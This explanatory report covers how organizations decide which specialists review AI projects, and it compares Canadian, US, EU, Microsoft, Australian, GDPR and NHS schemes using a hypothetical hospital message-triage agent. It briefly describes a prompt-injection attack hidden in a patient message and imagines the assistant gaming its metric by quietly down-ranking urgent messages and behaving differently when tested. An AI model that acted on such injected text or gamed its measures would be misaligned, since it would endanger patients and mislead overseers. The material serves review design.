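# How organizations decide which specialists must review an AI project, and when

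## What has to be decided before an AI project starts

In a specialist review of an AI project, people who know one kind of risk well and who are not building the system examine the planned system. Hospitals, banks, government departments and technology companies all do this in some form. Such specialists are scarce, and few organizations could have all of them review every chatbot and forecasting tool. So an organization needs a rule for which specialists must review which projects.

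The review rule has to specify who reviews a project, at what stage, and with what power. A signature on a single sign-off form doesn't show whether the signer had the right knowledge, saw the plan while it could still change, or was free to refuse.

Older kinds of review show that the three decisions can be made largely independently of each other. Under EU privacy law, many organizations must appoint a data protection officer. According to the European Data Protection Board's guide *Data Protection Officer*, the officer should be involved "from the earliest stage possible" and reports to the highest level of management, which may not dictate the officer's conclusions or dismiss the officer for reaching them. But the officer only advises, so management can disagree and proceed, and it remains responsible for obeying the law.

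American research ethics boards have much more power. The eCFR's *IRB Functions and Operations*, part of the US government's online edition of federal regulations, lets a board approve a medical study, require changes first, or refuse it. Hospital officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. For some low-risk studies, one experienced member can review alone and may approve the study or require changes, but only the full board may refuse it.

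Reviewers can be given separate powers to advise, set conditions or veto. A team may disregard advice, but it must meet any conditions before going ahead, and a veto stops the project unless the reviewer withdraws it.

Reviewers need more than formal power to change a project. US bank regulators use the phrase "effective challenge" for expert criticism that changes a model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists three requirements for it: expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The guidance does not bind banks, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank could not simply apply it to a chatbot. The test is still useful because it explains why a well-qualified reviewer's accurate memo can have no effect if the reviewer lacks influence.

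Independence here means the distance, in reporting line and in interest, between a reviewer and the team under review. It is different from power, since a manager on the project team may have a veto without being independent. A data protection officer has a good deal of independence but no veto. An organization's head of IT cannot also hold that post, because the head of IT helps decide what the organization does with the data.

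### The example project

This report applies each rule below to the same imaginary project so that readers can compare the results. A hospital group plans an assistant for the messages that patients send through its online portal. It would buy a general-purpose language model from an outside company rather than train its own. The assistant would read each message together with the patient's health record, rank the messages by urgency for the staff, and book appointments. Because it could book appointments, it would be an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and taking actions. The plan does not include diagnosing, prescribing or answering medical questions. The hospital group has to choose its reviewers while the assistant is still only a proposal. The example doesn't specify a country because the rules come from several legal systems.

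*Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested six models on 1,303 portal messages, 134 of them urgent. OpenAI's GPT-5 missed none of the urgent messages, and one model that ran on the hospital's own computers matched the cloud services. That is a strong result, but a perfect score on 134 messages is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true miss rate of about 2 percent. A hospital group that receives 1,000 urgent messages a month would then miss about 20 of them. A count of misses also leaves out false alarms, which matter to the nurses who have to work through the list.

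Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina has gone further and put an AI voice agent into daily use on its nurse phone line. Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the institute is extending the agent to all eight of its locations, after a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. That figure doesn't measure whether callers who needed a nurse still reached one in time, and a clinician is needed to ask that question properly.

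### Four kinds of reviewer

A security reviewer studies how someone could attack a system, misuse it or make it leak information. At the hospital, the reviewer would most likely catch the risk of prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows instructions contained in the text it was given to process. A patient, or someone using a patient's account, could end a message with a line telling the assistant to rank it first and cancel other people's bookings to make room. Microsoft's reviewers listed this kind of attack among the key risks of Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings for office workers (Microsoft, *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, 2026). A clinician who tests the assistant on real patients' messages would probably never encounter such an attack.

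The privacy reviewer checks that the use of personal data is lawful and limited, which good security alone does not ensure. *Relationship Between Cybersecurity and Privacy*, from the US standards institute NIST, explains that processing data can create privacy risks "that are unrelated to cybersecurity incidents". Suppose the assistant opens a patient's complete record for every message. When someone asks to move a physiotherapy appointment, the model reads ten years of psychiatric notes to rank the request. The ranking is correct and there has been no unauthorized access, but a privacy reviewer would ask why the assistant needs those notes and whether the company that sells the model keeps a copy. The Boston result bears on the second question, since a model on the hospital's own computers need not send records to an outside company.

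Domain-safety reviewers look for harm within the field of use, so in a hospital they are clinicians. The English health service has made this a defined job, requiring both the maker of a health IT system and the organization that deploys it to name a clinical safety officer. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration and training in clinical risk. The officer oversees a hazard log, which records each way the product could hurt a patient and what the organization has done about it, and a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe to release. The standards behind the role currently require a maker to have the officer in place throughout development, but NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* has reopened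 them for consultation.

A clinician may notice risks that an engineer would not. Microsoft gives an example from Copilot Health, its consumer service for health questions. A user mentions a sore calf but leaves out a recent long-haul flight. To a doctor, the two together suggest a possible blood clot. An assistant that considers only what the patient wrote would rank the message near the bottom, even if there were no attacker, misuse of data or software fault.

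The last specialist, the alignment reviewer, checks whether a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developers did not intend. If the hospital group judged its assistant by how few urgent messages remained open at the end of the day, the assistant could improve that number by ranking doubtful messages one step lower, or by booking a distant appointment so that a message counted as dealt with. It might do this in daily use but not in tests. A clinician checking individual rankings would see a series of borderline but defensible decisions, and security and privacy reviewers would find nothing wrong. To find the pattern, a reviewer has to question the measure itself and compare the assistant's behavior under different conditions.

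Checking a model for unintended aims is the least settled of the four jobs. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) suggests eight roles for a risk team, including security staff, legal and compliance professionals and experts in the field of use, but none has this check as its stated task. The work does exist at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of *scheming*, or covertly pursuing aims its developers would reject. Their backgrounds were in system safety assurance, AI safety governance, machine learning and AI evaluation, so even this review drew on several professions. To avoid groupthink, they recommend that reviewers form their own view of some questions,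 such as how harm could come about, before hearing the developer's. It is doubtful that a hospital could hire reviewers of this kind.

The four areas of review overlap. A careful security reviewer would also object to an assistant that opens whole records, because a stolen account would expose more data. The examples show what each reviewer would look at first.

### Stages of a project

Researchers divide the life of an AI system into slightly different stages. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) starts with "value proposition", where an organization asks whether AI would improve on present practice, and ends with monitoring. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses six stages and stresses that teams move back and forth between them. The list below has eight stages, with internal use and later changes separated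 because each gives reviewers another chance to step in.

| Stage | What happens in the hospital's project |
|---|---|
| Idea | Managers ask whether software should rank messages at all |
| Design | The team chooses a model, decides which parts of the record it may read, and decides whether it may book without asking |
| Data and training | The seller has already trained the model; the hospital gathers past messages of known urgency and connects its records |
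| Testing | The team compares the assistant's rankings with those of nurses |
| Internal use | Staff try the assistant while nurses still read every message in the old way |
| Release | The rankings begin to decide which patients hear back first |
| Operation | Staff work with the assistant daily and log its mistakes |
| Change | The seller replaces the model, or the hospital gives the assistant a new task |

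Buying the model changes how much each of these stages matters, because most of the training happened at another company before the hospital had the idea for the project. The Federal Reserve warns banks that a seller may withhold code, data and methods, but it still expects banks to understand the design and performance of what they buy. The best time for the hospital to ask the seller for that information is before it signs the contract.

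The last row is easy to overlook. A US research ethics board must approve changes to a study before they take effect, unless an immediate danger to participants leaves no time. The UK government tells departments that AI systems have "no 'final version' to validate against", and suggests that departments consider reassessing the risks when the underlying model changes. In the example project, the seller could change the model without anyone at the hospital planning it.

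### Review and supervision

A reviewer examines a project's plans, tests and evidence and influences whether and how it continues, while a supervisor watches the system in use and steps in on single cases, like the nurse who moves a message up the list. Copilot Cowork had a special review before release because it can act for users, and in daily use a person must approve each action that sends or changes content, unless the original instructions already allowed it.

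Supervision during use and specialist review cannot replace each other. The nurse sees one message at a time and cannot know that the seller keeps copies of patients' records. A privacy reviewer can find that out before release, but won't be there when a ranking is wrong. Reviewers do often decide how much supervision a system needs. Kim and colleagues make a related distinction between audits, which mostly come after deployment and concern results, and assurance, which runs through the whole project and also covers how people did the work. Specialist review, as discussed here, is closer to assurance.

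### The terms of sorting

Triage here means the first sorting of projects, not patients, to decide how much review each project gets and from whom. It is often based on an impact assessment, a structured questionnaire or report on whom a system could affect and how. One possible result is a tier, a risk level for the whole project with its own review requirements. The hospital's message-ranking assistant, for example, might be placed in a "high" tier that requires a fixed set of reviewers. A trigger is a single fact that requires a particular reviewer, whatever the project's overall risk. The assistant reads health records, so the privacy reviewer must review it.

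A gate is a point that a project cannot pass without a stated review or approval. Some gates allow exceptions. The Federal Reserve expects banks to check a model before first using it, but accepts that an urgent business need may require using it sooner. In that case, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

Sorting can also go wrong at the start. If the hospital's team describes its assistant as a tool for tidying an inbox, the project may end up in a low tier where no clinician will review it. Placing a project in a lower tier than its risks warrant is called under-classification. It is hard to notice because the people who would have objected never hear of the project.

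An organization can choose among five competing rules for sorting projects for review. It can sort them by the consequences of a system's use, give each discipline its own triggers for review, sort by the underlying model's capabilities, let software do the sorting and reserve specialists for hard cases, or bring in outside reviewers. The rules reflect different views on whether anyone can sort a project correctly before it exists, whether specialists matched to a risk find more than other reviewers do, what the documented failures show, and when each reviewer should enter.

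## Sorting projects by the consequences of their use

People who want to sort projects by consequences argue that the use of an AI system should decide how much review it gets, with more review when a wrong output could do more harm or harm that is harder to undo. For example, a hospital could use the same language model to write its canteen menu and to rank patients' messages. An error in the menu would usually do little harm, while an error in the ranking could leave a patient with a blood clot waiting over a weekend.

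The rule lets a team sort a project while it is still an idea, because the team usually knows what it wants a system to do before it chooses a model. It directs scarce specialists to the projects where mistakes would do the most harm. It also covers simple software, which can do as much damage as advanced software when officials rely on it. The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), bars federal agencies from exempting a model because it is small or technically simple. Canada's federal rules cover some software that contains no AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

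Governments also have a legal reason to sort projects this way. An official who deports someone must follow a more careful procedure than one who refuses a parking permit. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defined procedural fairness as a legal requirement that becomes stricter as a decision becomes more significant for a person's rights and interests. On this view, an official who hands part of a decision to software still owes the person the same care, which includes reviewing the software.

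A severity rating does not show which specialists a project needs, though. A serious error in the hospital's assistant could come from an attacker, a misread symptom or a model that keeps its own numbers low, and each needs a different reviewer. Some governments and companies that sort by consequences specify the expertise they want, while others mostly set the amount of review.

### Canada's questionnaire

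Canada uses a score to apply the rule. Its directive covers about 97 federal institutions when they use software to make or support administrative decisions, which are decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include decisions on permits, benefits and entry to the country. The directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision and the system only provides a score or a summary.

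The project team completes the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Up to 55 of those points depend on the data the system uses, 52 on the system's impact on people, 22 on the project's circumstances, 17 on the system itself, 15 on the algorithm and 8 on the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover consultations and safeguards. If the team earns at least 80 percent of those points, the tool deducts 15 percent from the risk score.

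The result, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, puts the project at one of four levels. Each level has its own minimum requirement for peer review, the Canadian term for an examination by experts who did not work on the system.

| Level | Score | Official description | Minimum peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little to no impact | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate impact | One expert, one report |
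| III | 51–75% | High impact | One expert, one report |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high impact | Two experts, two independent reports |

The deduction for safeguards can reduce the number of experts a project needs. A project with 149 risk points has 88 percent of the maximum and belongs at Level IV. If its team has documented enough safeguards, the score falls to just under 75 percent and the project moves to Level III, where one expert is enough. That expert still checks the team's answers, but there is no second, independent report.

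The weights also prevent even the worst possible consequences from lifting a project into the upper half of the scale by themselves, which is odd for a scheme about consequences. A project that collected every available point for its impact on people and for the type of decision, and none elsewhere, would score 36 percent and land at Level II, "moderate impact". Real projects of that gravity would collect other points too, because a department that decides asylum claims, for example, also handles sensitive data. A team must also choose the lowest-scoring option whenever it does not know an answer, so an early proposal may score lower than the finished system.

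### Canada's expert reviewers

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* advises departments to choose reviewers with specialized knowledge relevant to the project, in technical and ethical fields. The technical fields include machine learning, data science, statistics, computer science and systems engineering. The ethical fields include ethics, privacy, public policy, diversity and inclusion, and human-centred design. Each reviewer should have at least five years of work experience, though a department may accept a combination of education and experience instead. Reviewers can come from government, universities, civil society or private companies.

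Few people have five years' experience in both machine learning and privacy. The government strongly recommends several reviewers at every level, but a department can meet the Level III minimum with one.

The list does not include expertise in the field of use. A department may choose a doctor to review a medical system, and the demand for relevant knowledge favors that choice, but no rule requires it. The list does not include security expertise either. The peer reviewer confirms that the department has completed a security assessment and obtained permission to operate the system, a check that a statistician could make without knowing how to test the system's security.

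Departments choose their own reviewers, which can weaken the reviewers' independence. To limit this risk, reviewers must disclose any earlier work on the system, any ties to the department and any payment for the review. The government advises departments to choose outside reviewers, and warns that two departments that review each other's projects may look biased. A reviewer whose conflict of interest cannot be mitigated must withdraw.

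The reviewer has little formal power over the project. The department responds to the report with changes or with reasons for rejecting the recommendations, and the senior official in charge of the program considers the report and the response before launch. The department must then publish the review or a plain-language summary, so ignoring serious criticism would at least be embarrassing. The reviewer can interrupt the process only if the questionnaire contains discrepancies that require an update. The review should then pause until the department has dealt with them, because a wrong level could mean applying the wrong requirements.

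The Treasury Board Secretariat updated the directive in June 2025, after a fourth review, according to a presentation hosted by the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO). Departments were given until 24 June 2026 to make their existing systems comply, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*. The minimum numbers of experts stayed the same, but departments can apparently no longer publish a system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting an expert, as the 2023 text allowed. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of proposed amendments, dropped that option, and the current guide to peer review mentions only experts.

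The same proposal would have required a senior official to approve systems at Levels I and II, which needed no approval under the 2023 text. In both texts, the head of the department approves Level III systems, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, approves Level IV systems. These approvals bring in people with more authority, but not necessarily more knowledge of the risk.

Some specialists take part regardless of the project's level. Every department must consult its lawyers from the concept stage, and its privacy office should examine any system that uses personal information or otherwise affects privacy. The Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) also tells departments to consult security and data ethics staff before they adopt AI. Canada's requirements are therefore most precise about which experts to involve when they do not depend on the level, since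 a higher level mainly adds people from a broad pool.

### The American "high-impact" test

US federal agencies use a yes-or-no test. Under M-25-21, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights and privacy; access to housing, credit or employment; human health and safety; and critical infrastructure. As in Canada, a system can qualify whether or not a person oversees the decision.

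Borderline cases depend on the words "principal basis". An AI system can contribute to a medical or policing decision without being high-impact if officials base the decision mainly on something else. The Office of Management and Budget limits this exception by listing 15 groups of uses it presumes to be high-impact. The entry for health care includes patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. An official who believes a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can later reclassify the use as high-impact.

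Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact system. They must test it before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor it in use, train its operators and provide human oversight. They must also offer affected people a timely human review or appeal where appropriate, and let users and the public give feedback. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, and they must safely stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

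The impact assessment includes an independent review, in which someone in the agency who took no part in development reads the assessment and identifies concerns or gaps. The official who decides whether to accept the risk must receive those comments but may accept the risk despite them.

The memorandum requires this reviewer to be independent of the project but sets no qualifications. A budget analyst with no role in a cancer-screening project could therefore review it without understanding its risks. Agencies may set a higher standard than this federal minimum, and should.

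The memorandum names specific kinds of expertise at a higher level of the agency. Each large agency must have an AI governance board that includes the offices responsible for cybersecurity, data, statistics, law, privacy and civil rights, among others. The board can also consult outside experts who know a particular sector. This is a broader range of disciplines than Canada requires for peer review. But the board coordinates the agency's use of AI as a whole, and the memorandum does not require it to examine each project.

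Chief AI officers can also waive any of the minimum practices, including the independent review, for a particular system if they find in writing that the practice would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and publish a summary, and the officer must recertify it every year. Small, short pilots do not need a waiver if the officer certifies them, and the agency must apply the minimum practices to them only where practicable.

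Chief AI officers must also promote the adoption of AI in their agencies, so the official who decides which systems may skip a safeguard is under pressure to launch more systems. The officer must coordinate with "other relevant officials", but these need not include a specialist in the risk concerned.

### The European classes

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides AI systems into classes by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. In 2026, legislators also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). High-risk systems are legal, but their makers have to manage risks, keep documentation and build in human oversight. Makers of chatbots and some other systems mainly have to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI. The Act places few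 or no requirements on most other systems.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) gives two ways for an AI system to be classed as high-risk. The system may be a product, or a safety component of a product, for which EU product law already requires an outside check, as it does for many medical devices. Or its intended purpose may be listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. According to a summary of the draft by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, having a human in the process does not by itself take a listed system out of the high-risk class.

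Article 6(3) does exempt some systems on the list. A provider, which is the organization that develops a system or has it developed, can use the exemption if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and does one of four limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories
- improving work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
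- finding patterns or deviations in past human decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing the human judgment
- preparing for an assessment, for example by translating documents that an official will then read

The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, including health, behavior or performance at work.

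Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, and they must document their reasons. The Commission wanted to spare them from registering exempt systems in an EU database. Legislators instead kept a simpler form of registration, the law firm Freshfields reports. Outsiders can use the database to find systems that providers have classified as not high-risk.

Even a high-risk system may never have an outside reviewer. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider checks its own compliance. The exception is biometrics, where a notified body (an organization a government has authorized to assess products) must assess the system unless the provider has fully applied recognized technical standards. AI in regulated products goes through the assessment that the product law already requires. An outside assessor may therefore examine a high-risk medical device, while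 the maker of a high-risk tool for screening job applicants assesses it alone.

The Act specifies expertise mainly for notified bodies, which need technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant kinds of AI. It does not list the professions a provider must involve in its own assessment, so a company could satisfy the procedure with engineers and lawyers if their documentation met the Act's requirements.

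The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems, listed in Annex III, from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed that date. The duties now apply to these systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and to high-risk AI inside products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade federation for leasing companies.

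Organizations that want to classify their projects early also have to work with unfinished guidance. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt its final guidelines by the end of 2026. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Microsoft and Australia

Some companies have adopted the rule for their own products. At Microsoft, a project goes to the Sensitive Uses program if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Teams have made more than 1,900 submissions to the program since 2019.

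Microsoft's Sensitive Uses program handled more than 450 reviews from July 2025 to June 2026. Microsoft reports that over 30 percent of the cases involved agents and about 30 percent came from staff who build custom systems for customers. In the same year, the company carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features. That is more than five times the number of Sensitive Uses reviews, so the program's criteria seem to select projects for extra review, not to determine whether a project is reviewed at all.

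The criteria list harms, and the people who run the program choose the experts. This makes the criteria easy for a product team to apply. An engineer may not know whether a project needs a psychologist or a human rights lawyer, but can still see that a chatbot for distressed teenagers might cause psychological injury. Readers can't tell from the number of cases alone which professions took part or how often a review changed a product.

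In a pilot of the Australian federal government's AI assurance framework, projects with a medium or high rating had to go through legal review. This is the most direct link between a tier and a discipline in any of these schemes, but these projects went to legal review whether the risk was an attack by hackers or dangerous medical advice.

The table separates what increases the amount of review from the expertise that each scheme names.

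| Scheme | What brings more review | Expertise named |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A higher score on the questionnaire | Technical and ethical fields for peer reviewers; lawyers and privacy staff outside the levels |
| M-25-21 | A "high-impact" use | None for the independent reviewer; several disciplines for the agency's board |
| EU AI Act | Product law or a purpose listed in Annex III | None for self-assessment; technical, legal and scientific staff at notified bodies |
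| Microsoft's Sensitive Uses | Any of three kinds of harm | None in the criteria |
| Australia's pilot | A medium or high rating | Lawyers |

### The hospital's assistant under this rule

Most of these schemes would give the hospital group's assistant extra review, though not by the same reviewers, because a late answer to an urgent message can injure or kill a patient.

Canada's directive does not bind hospitals, but a hospital group could borrow it. The Government of Canada says the directive covers a similar task, sorting clients' applications by complexity using machine-defined criteria. The assistant would probably be rated Level II or III. Most delays would be short and reversible, which fits the proposed description of Level II, but a delay for the patient with a blood clot might not be. The assistant would also read sensitive records and free text, which the Government of Canada associates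 with higher levels of risk.

Both levels require at least one expert, so the choice between them doesn't affect the minimum number. It could affect the design, however, because both the 2023 text and the proposed amendments require a human to make the final decision at Level III. If booking an appointment counts as a decision, the assistant could no longer book one without asking.

The one expert might be a statistician, who would notice that a test with 134 urgent messages is too small to rule out a worrying miss rate, but who would probably not recognize a sore calf after a long flight as a possible blood clot. Privacy officials would also examine the project because it uses personal information, and someone would have to complete a security assessment. A clinician would take part only if the hospital group chose one as its expert or added one voluntarily.

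M-25-21 would apply if a federal department, such as Veterans Affairs, ran the hospitals. Ranking patients by urgency looks like patient risk assessment, one of the uses that the government presumes to be high-impact. The department would have only a weak argument that the ranking is not the principal basis for any decision about care. Nurses still read every message, but the ranking determines when they read the one at the bottom of the list.

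The department would then need an independent reviewer, such as a senior nurse from another hospital or an accountant. If the chief AI officer agreed, the department could also begin with a pilot in one clinic and apply the minimum practices only where practicable. A smaller pilot exposes fewer patients to a bad ranking but doesn't reduce the danger to each of them.

Under the EU Act, the assistant could need an outside examiner, an internal assessment or neither. Annex III includes emergency patient triage, and RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines discuss such systems as possible high-risk cases. The assistant could fall under that entry because its main task is to find emergencies among the portal's messages, although the hospital group could argue that the portal is for routine messages.

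If the assistant belongs on the list, the hospital group would probably be its provider, because the group is building the system around a purchased model. As the provider, it would check its own compliance. The group could not exempt the assistant by calling the ranking a narrow procedural task, since the assistant evaluates the health of individual patients and so profiles them. If EU law instead treats the assistant as a medical device that needs an outside check, a notified body would examine it.

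If neither description fits, the Act would not require a high-risk assessment. The law firm Gowling WLG emphasizes that a system's intended purpose is critical to its classification, and the provider writes the statement of that purpose. The hospital group's own wording could therefore influence whether anyone outside the group reviews the assistant.

Microsoft's criteria are quicker to apply. A missed emergency could cause physical injury, so the project would qualify for a Sensitive Uses review, in which the company would decide whom to involve. Under Australia's pilot, a lawyer would review the assistant if it received a medium or high rating. The lawyer might ask who is liable for a missed message but would have no particular skill in finding out why the assistant missed it.

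No rating in these schemes specifically requires an alignment reviewer, so nobody would be assigned to check whether the assistant ranks doubtful messages lower to reduce the number still open at the end of the day.

The hospital group could write its own version of the rule and require a clinician, a security reviewer and an alignment reviewer for every project in its highest tier. But that tier could also include software that screens the hospital's job applicants, since the EU list includes employment. The clinician would then have to review a recruitment tool, and the rule would not require the expert in employment discrimination that the project needs.

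## Giving each discipline its own trigger

A hospital group can avoid sending recruitment software to its clinicians by choosing reviewers based on specific facts about a project instead of its risk tier. A clinician reviews software that affects patients' care, and the privacy reviewer reviews software that uses personal data. A recruitment tool would then go to the privacy reviewer and an expert in employment discrimination, but not to a clinician, even if its overall risk was high.

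Safety engineers and data protection authorities already work this way in their own fields, partly because a single overall score can hide a severe hazard among several mild ones.

### How a total can hide a hazard

Suppose a hospital group scores every project from 0 to 4 on four hazards: clinical harm, security, privacy, and a model that pursues unintended aims. Each project's tier depends on its total score as a share of the maximum, 16. The table shows three imaginary projects. The last column shows which specialists would review each project if a score of 3 or 4 on any hazard triggered a review by the matching specialist.

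| Project | Clinical harm | Security | Privacy | Unintended aims | Share of maximum | Specialist under the trigger rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose calculator | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | Clinician |
| Meeting-room chatbot | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 31% | None |
| Appointment reminders | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | None |

The dose calculator suggests drug doses to nurses. It runs on a separate device, stores no patient data and takes no actions, so it scores 0 on everything except clinical harm, where it scores 4 because a wrong answer could kill a patient. Its total is 25 percent of the maximum, which would put it in the lowest tier on Canada's scale, with no peer review, and below the meeting-room chatbot. If the hospital group added four more hazards and the calculator scored 0 on all of them, its total would fall to 12.5 percent, though the calculator would be no safer. Under the trigger rule,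 its 4 for clinical harm would bring in a clinician at once, whatever its other scores.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, tackles the problem with a floor. According to the AEPD's *Risk management and impact assessment in processing personal data*, the overall risk may never be lower than the highest single risk. The guide includes a simple formula that respects this floor. A low risk has the value 0.2, a medium risk 0.5, a high risk 0.7 and a very high risk 0.9. Two risks, *a* and *b*, combine as

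*a* + *b* − (*a* × *b*)

and the result combines with the next risk in the same way. A final value of 0.9 or more means very high risk.

If the scores from 1 to 4 stand for the AEPD's four levels, the formula gives the dose calculator 0.9, which moves it from the lowest tier to very high risk. The appointment reminders score slightly higher. Their first two medium risks combine to 0.75, the third raises the value to 0.875 and the fourth to about 0.94. A project with a 4 on security and no other risks would also get 0.9, so the hospital group would have to go back to the separate scores to know whether to call a clinician or a security reviewer.

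A team can also overlook a severe hazard if it multiplies severity by likelihood, because a low likelihood brings down the score. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* calls this "false comfort", since a failure that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a product with users worldwide. It recommends using severity to decide which threats get attention and likelihood to shape the response.

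This argument from scale is weaker for a hospital. At 10,000 messages a month, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about once in eight years. Privacy regulators reach a similar conclusion without relying on scale. According to a note in the European Data Protection Board's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), a risk can be unacceptable because its consequences are extremely serious, however rarely it is expected to occur.

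### Privacy: the impact assessment

The best-known privacy trigger is Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). An organization must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. If it has a data protection officer, it must seek that officer's advice during the assessment.

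The article names three uses that always need an assessment:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them
- large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health data, or of data on criminal convictions
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area

National authorities must publish lists of other uses that need an assessment, and may publish lists of uses that don't.

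For everything else, the EDPB's template has a checklist of nine warning signs, including scoring people, combining datasets, using new technology and handling data about vulnerable people. Under the older EU guidelines that the template cites, two signs are usually enough to require an assessment. Counting signs is a little like scoring a project, except that harmless features don't lower the count.

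The template also lists the data protection officer's recommendation as a reason for an assessment. An officer who hears about a worrying project can propose a review even if nothing else would have triggered one. The organization has to record the officer's advice and explain what it did in response, which makes the advice harder to ignore quietly.

At the end of the form, the organization decides whether to abandon the plan, approve it, approve it with conditions, or consult the data protection authority. The officer can't veto the project, but the organization must consult the authority before starting the project if it can't reduce a high risk to an acceptable level.

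When the risk changes, Article 35 also requires the organization to check, where necessary, whether its use of the data still matches the assessment. If the seller of the hospital's language model replaced it with one that kept copies of patients' messages, the hospital would have to reopen its privacy review.

The template is not final. The public consultation on it ended on 9 June 2026, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA*, and organizations may use another format if it meets the requirements of Article 35.

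### Security: threat modeling

Threat modeling is a structured search for ways a system could fail or someone could misuse it. The team lists what it has to protect, then maps how the system really works, including where outside text enters and which tools the AI can use. It then works through possible attacks and accidents and changes the design to limit the damage. Microsoft includes threat modeling in its Security Development Lifecycle, the security practices its engineers follow when building software.

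Microsoft (2026) has extended the lifecycle to AI, with new guidance on threat modeling, monitoring, memory protection, agent identity and permissions, model release, and shutdown. Because of prompt injection, a security reviewer has to examine every place where an outsider's words can reach the model.

Agents add further threats. In the year to mid-2026, Microsoft introduced methods for finding four of them: misuse of tools, agents gaining permissions they should not have, interference between agents, and memory poisoning, in which someone plants false information for an agent to remember. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on these methods, though attendance figures don't show how many flaws they later found.

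Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* links precautions to specific facts about a project. If an application handles sensitive data, the team should treat all outside input as untrusted and keep it separate from the system's instructions. If an agent can use tools, it should have only the access it needs, and a person should confirm high-risk actions. If people will use the output for high-impact decisions, the system should show how uncertain that output is.

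These facts trigger precautions, but they don't necessarily bring in a specialist. Microsoft's security staff describe threat modeling as shared work for engineering, product and design teams, not a job only for security experts. That makes sense for a company with thousands of trained engineers, but at a hospital with three developers, the people who overlooked a weakness in the design would probably overlook it again in the threat model. A hospital that uses threat modeling as a review trigger should therefore also require a security reviewer from outside the team to examine the threat model.

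### Health: the clinical safety officer

England's health service has the most direct link between a field of use and a named specialist. Two standards, DCB0129 for makers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the organizations that deploy them, require a clinical safety officer. This requirement depends on the kind of product, not its score. Some digital products fall outside the standards, and NHS England points organizations to a tool for checking whether theirs does.

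The standards date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018. Health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, meaning they must consider them but may depart from them for good reason. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow a stricter duty to comply, which can also cover IT suppliers. NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use these powers. It consulted the public on revisions from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

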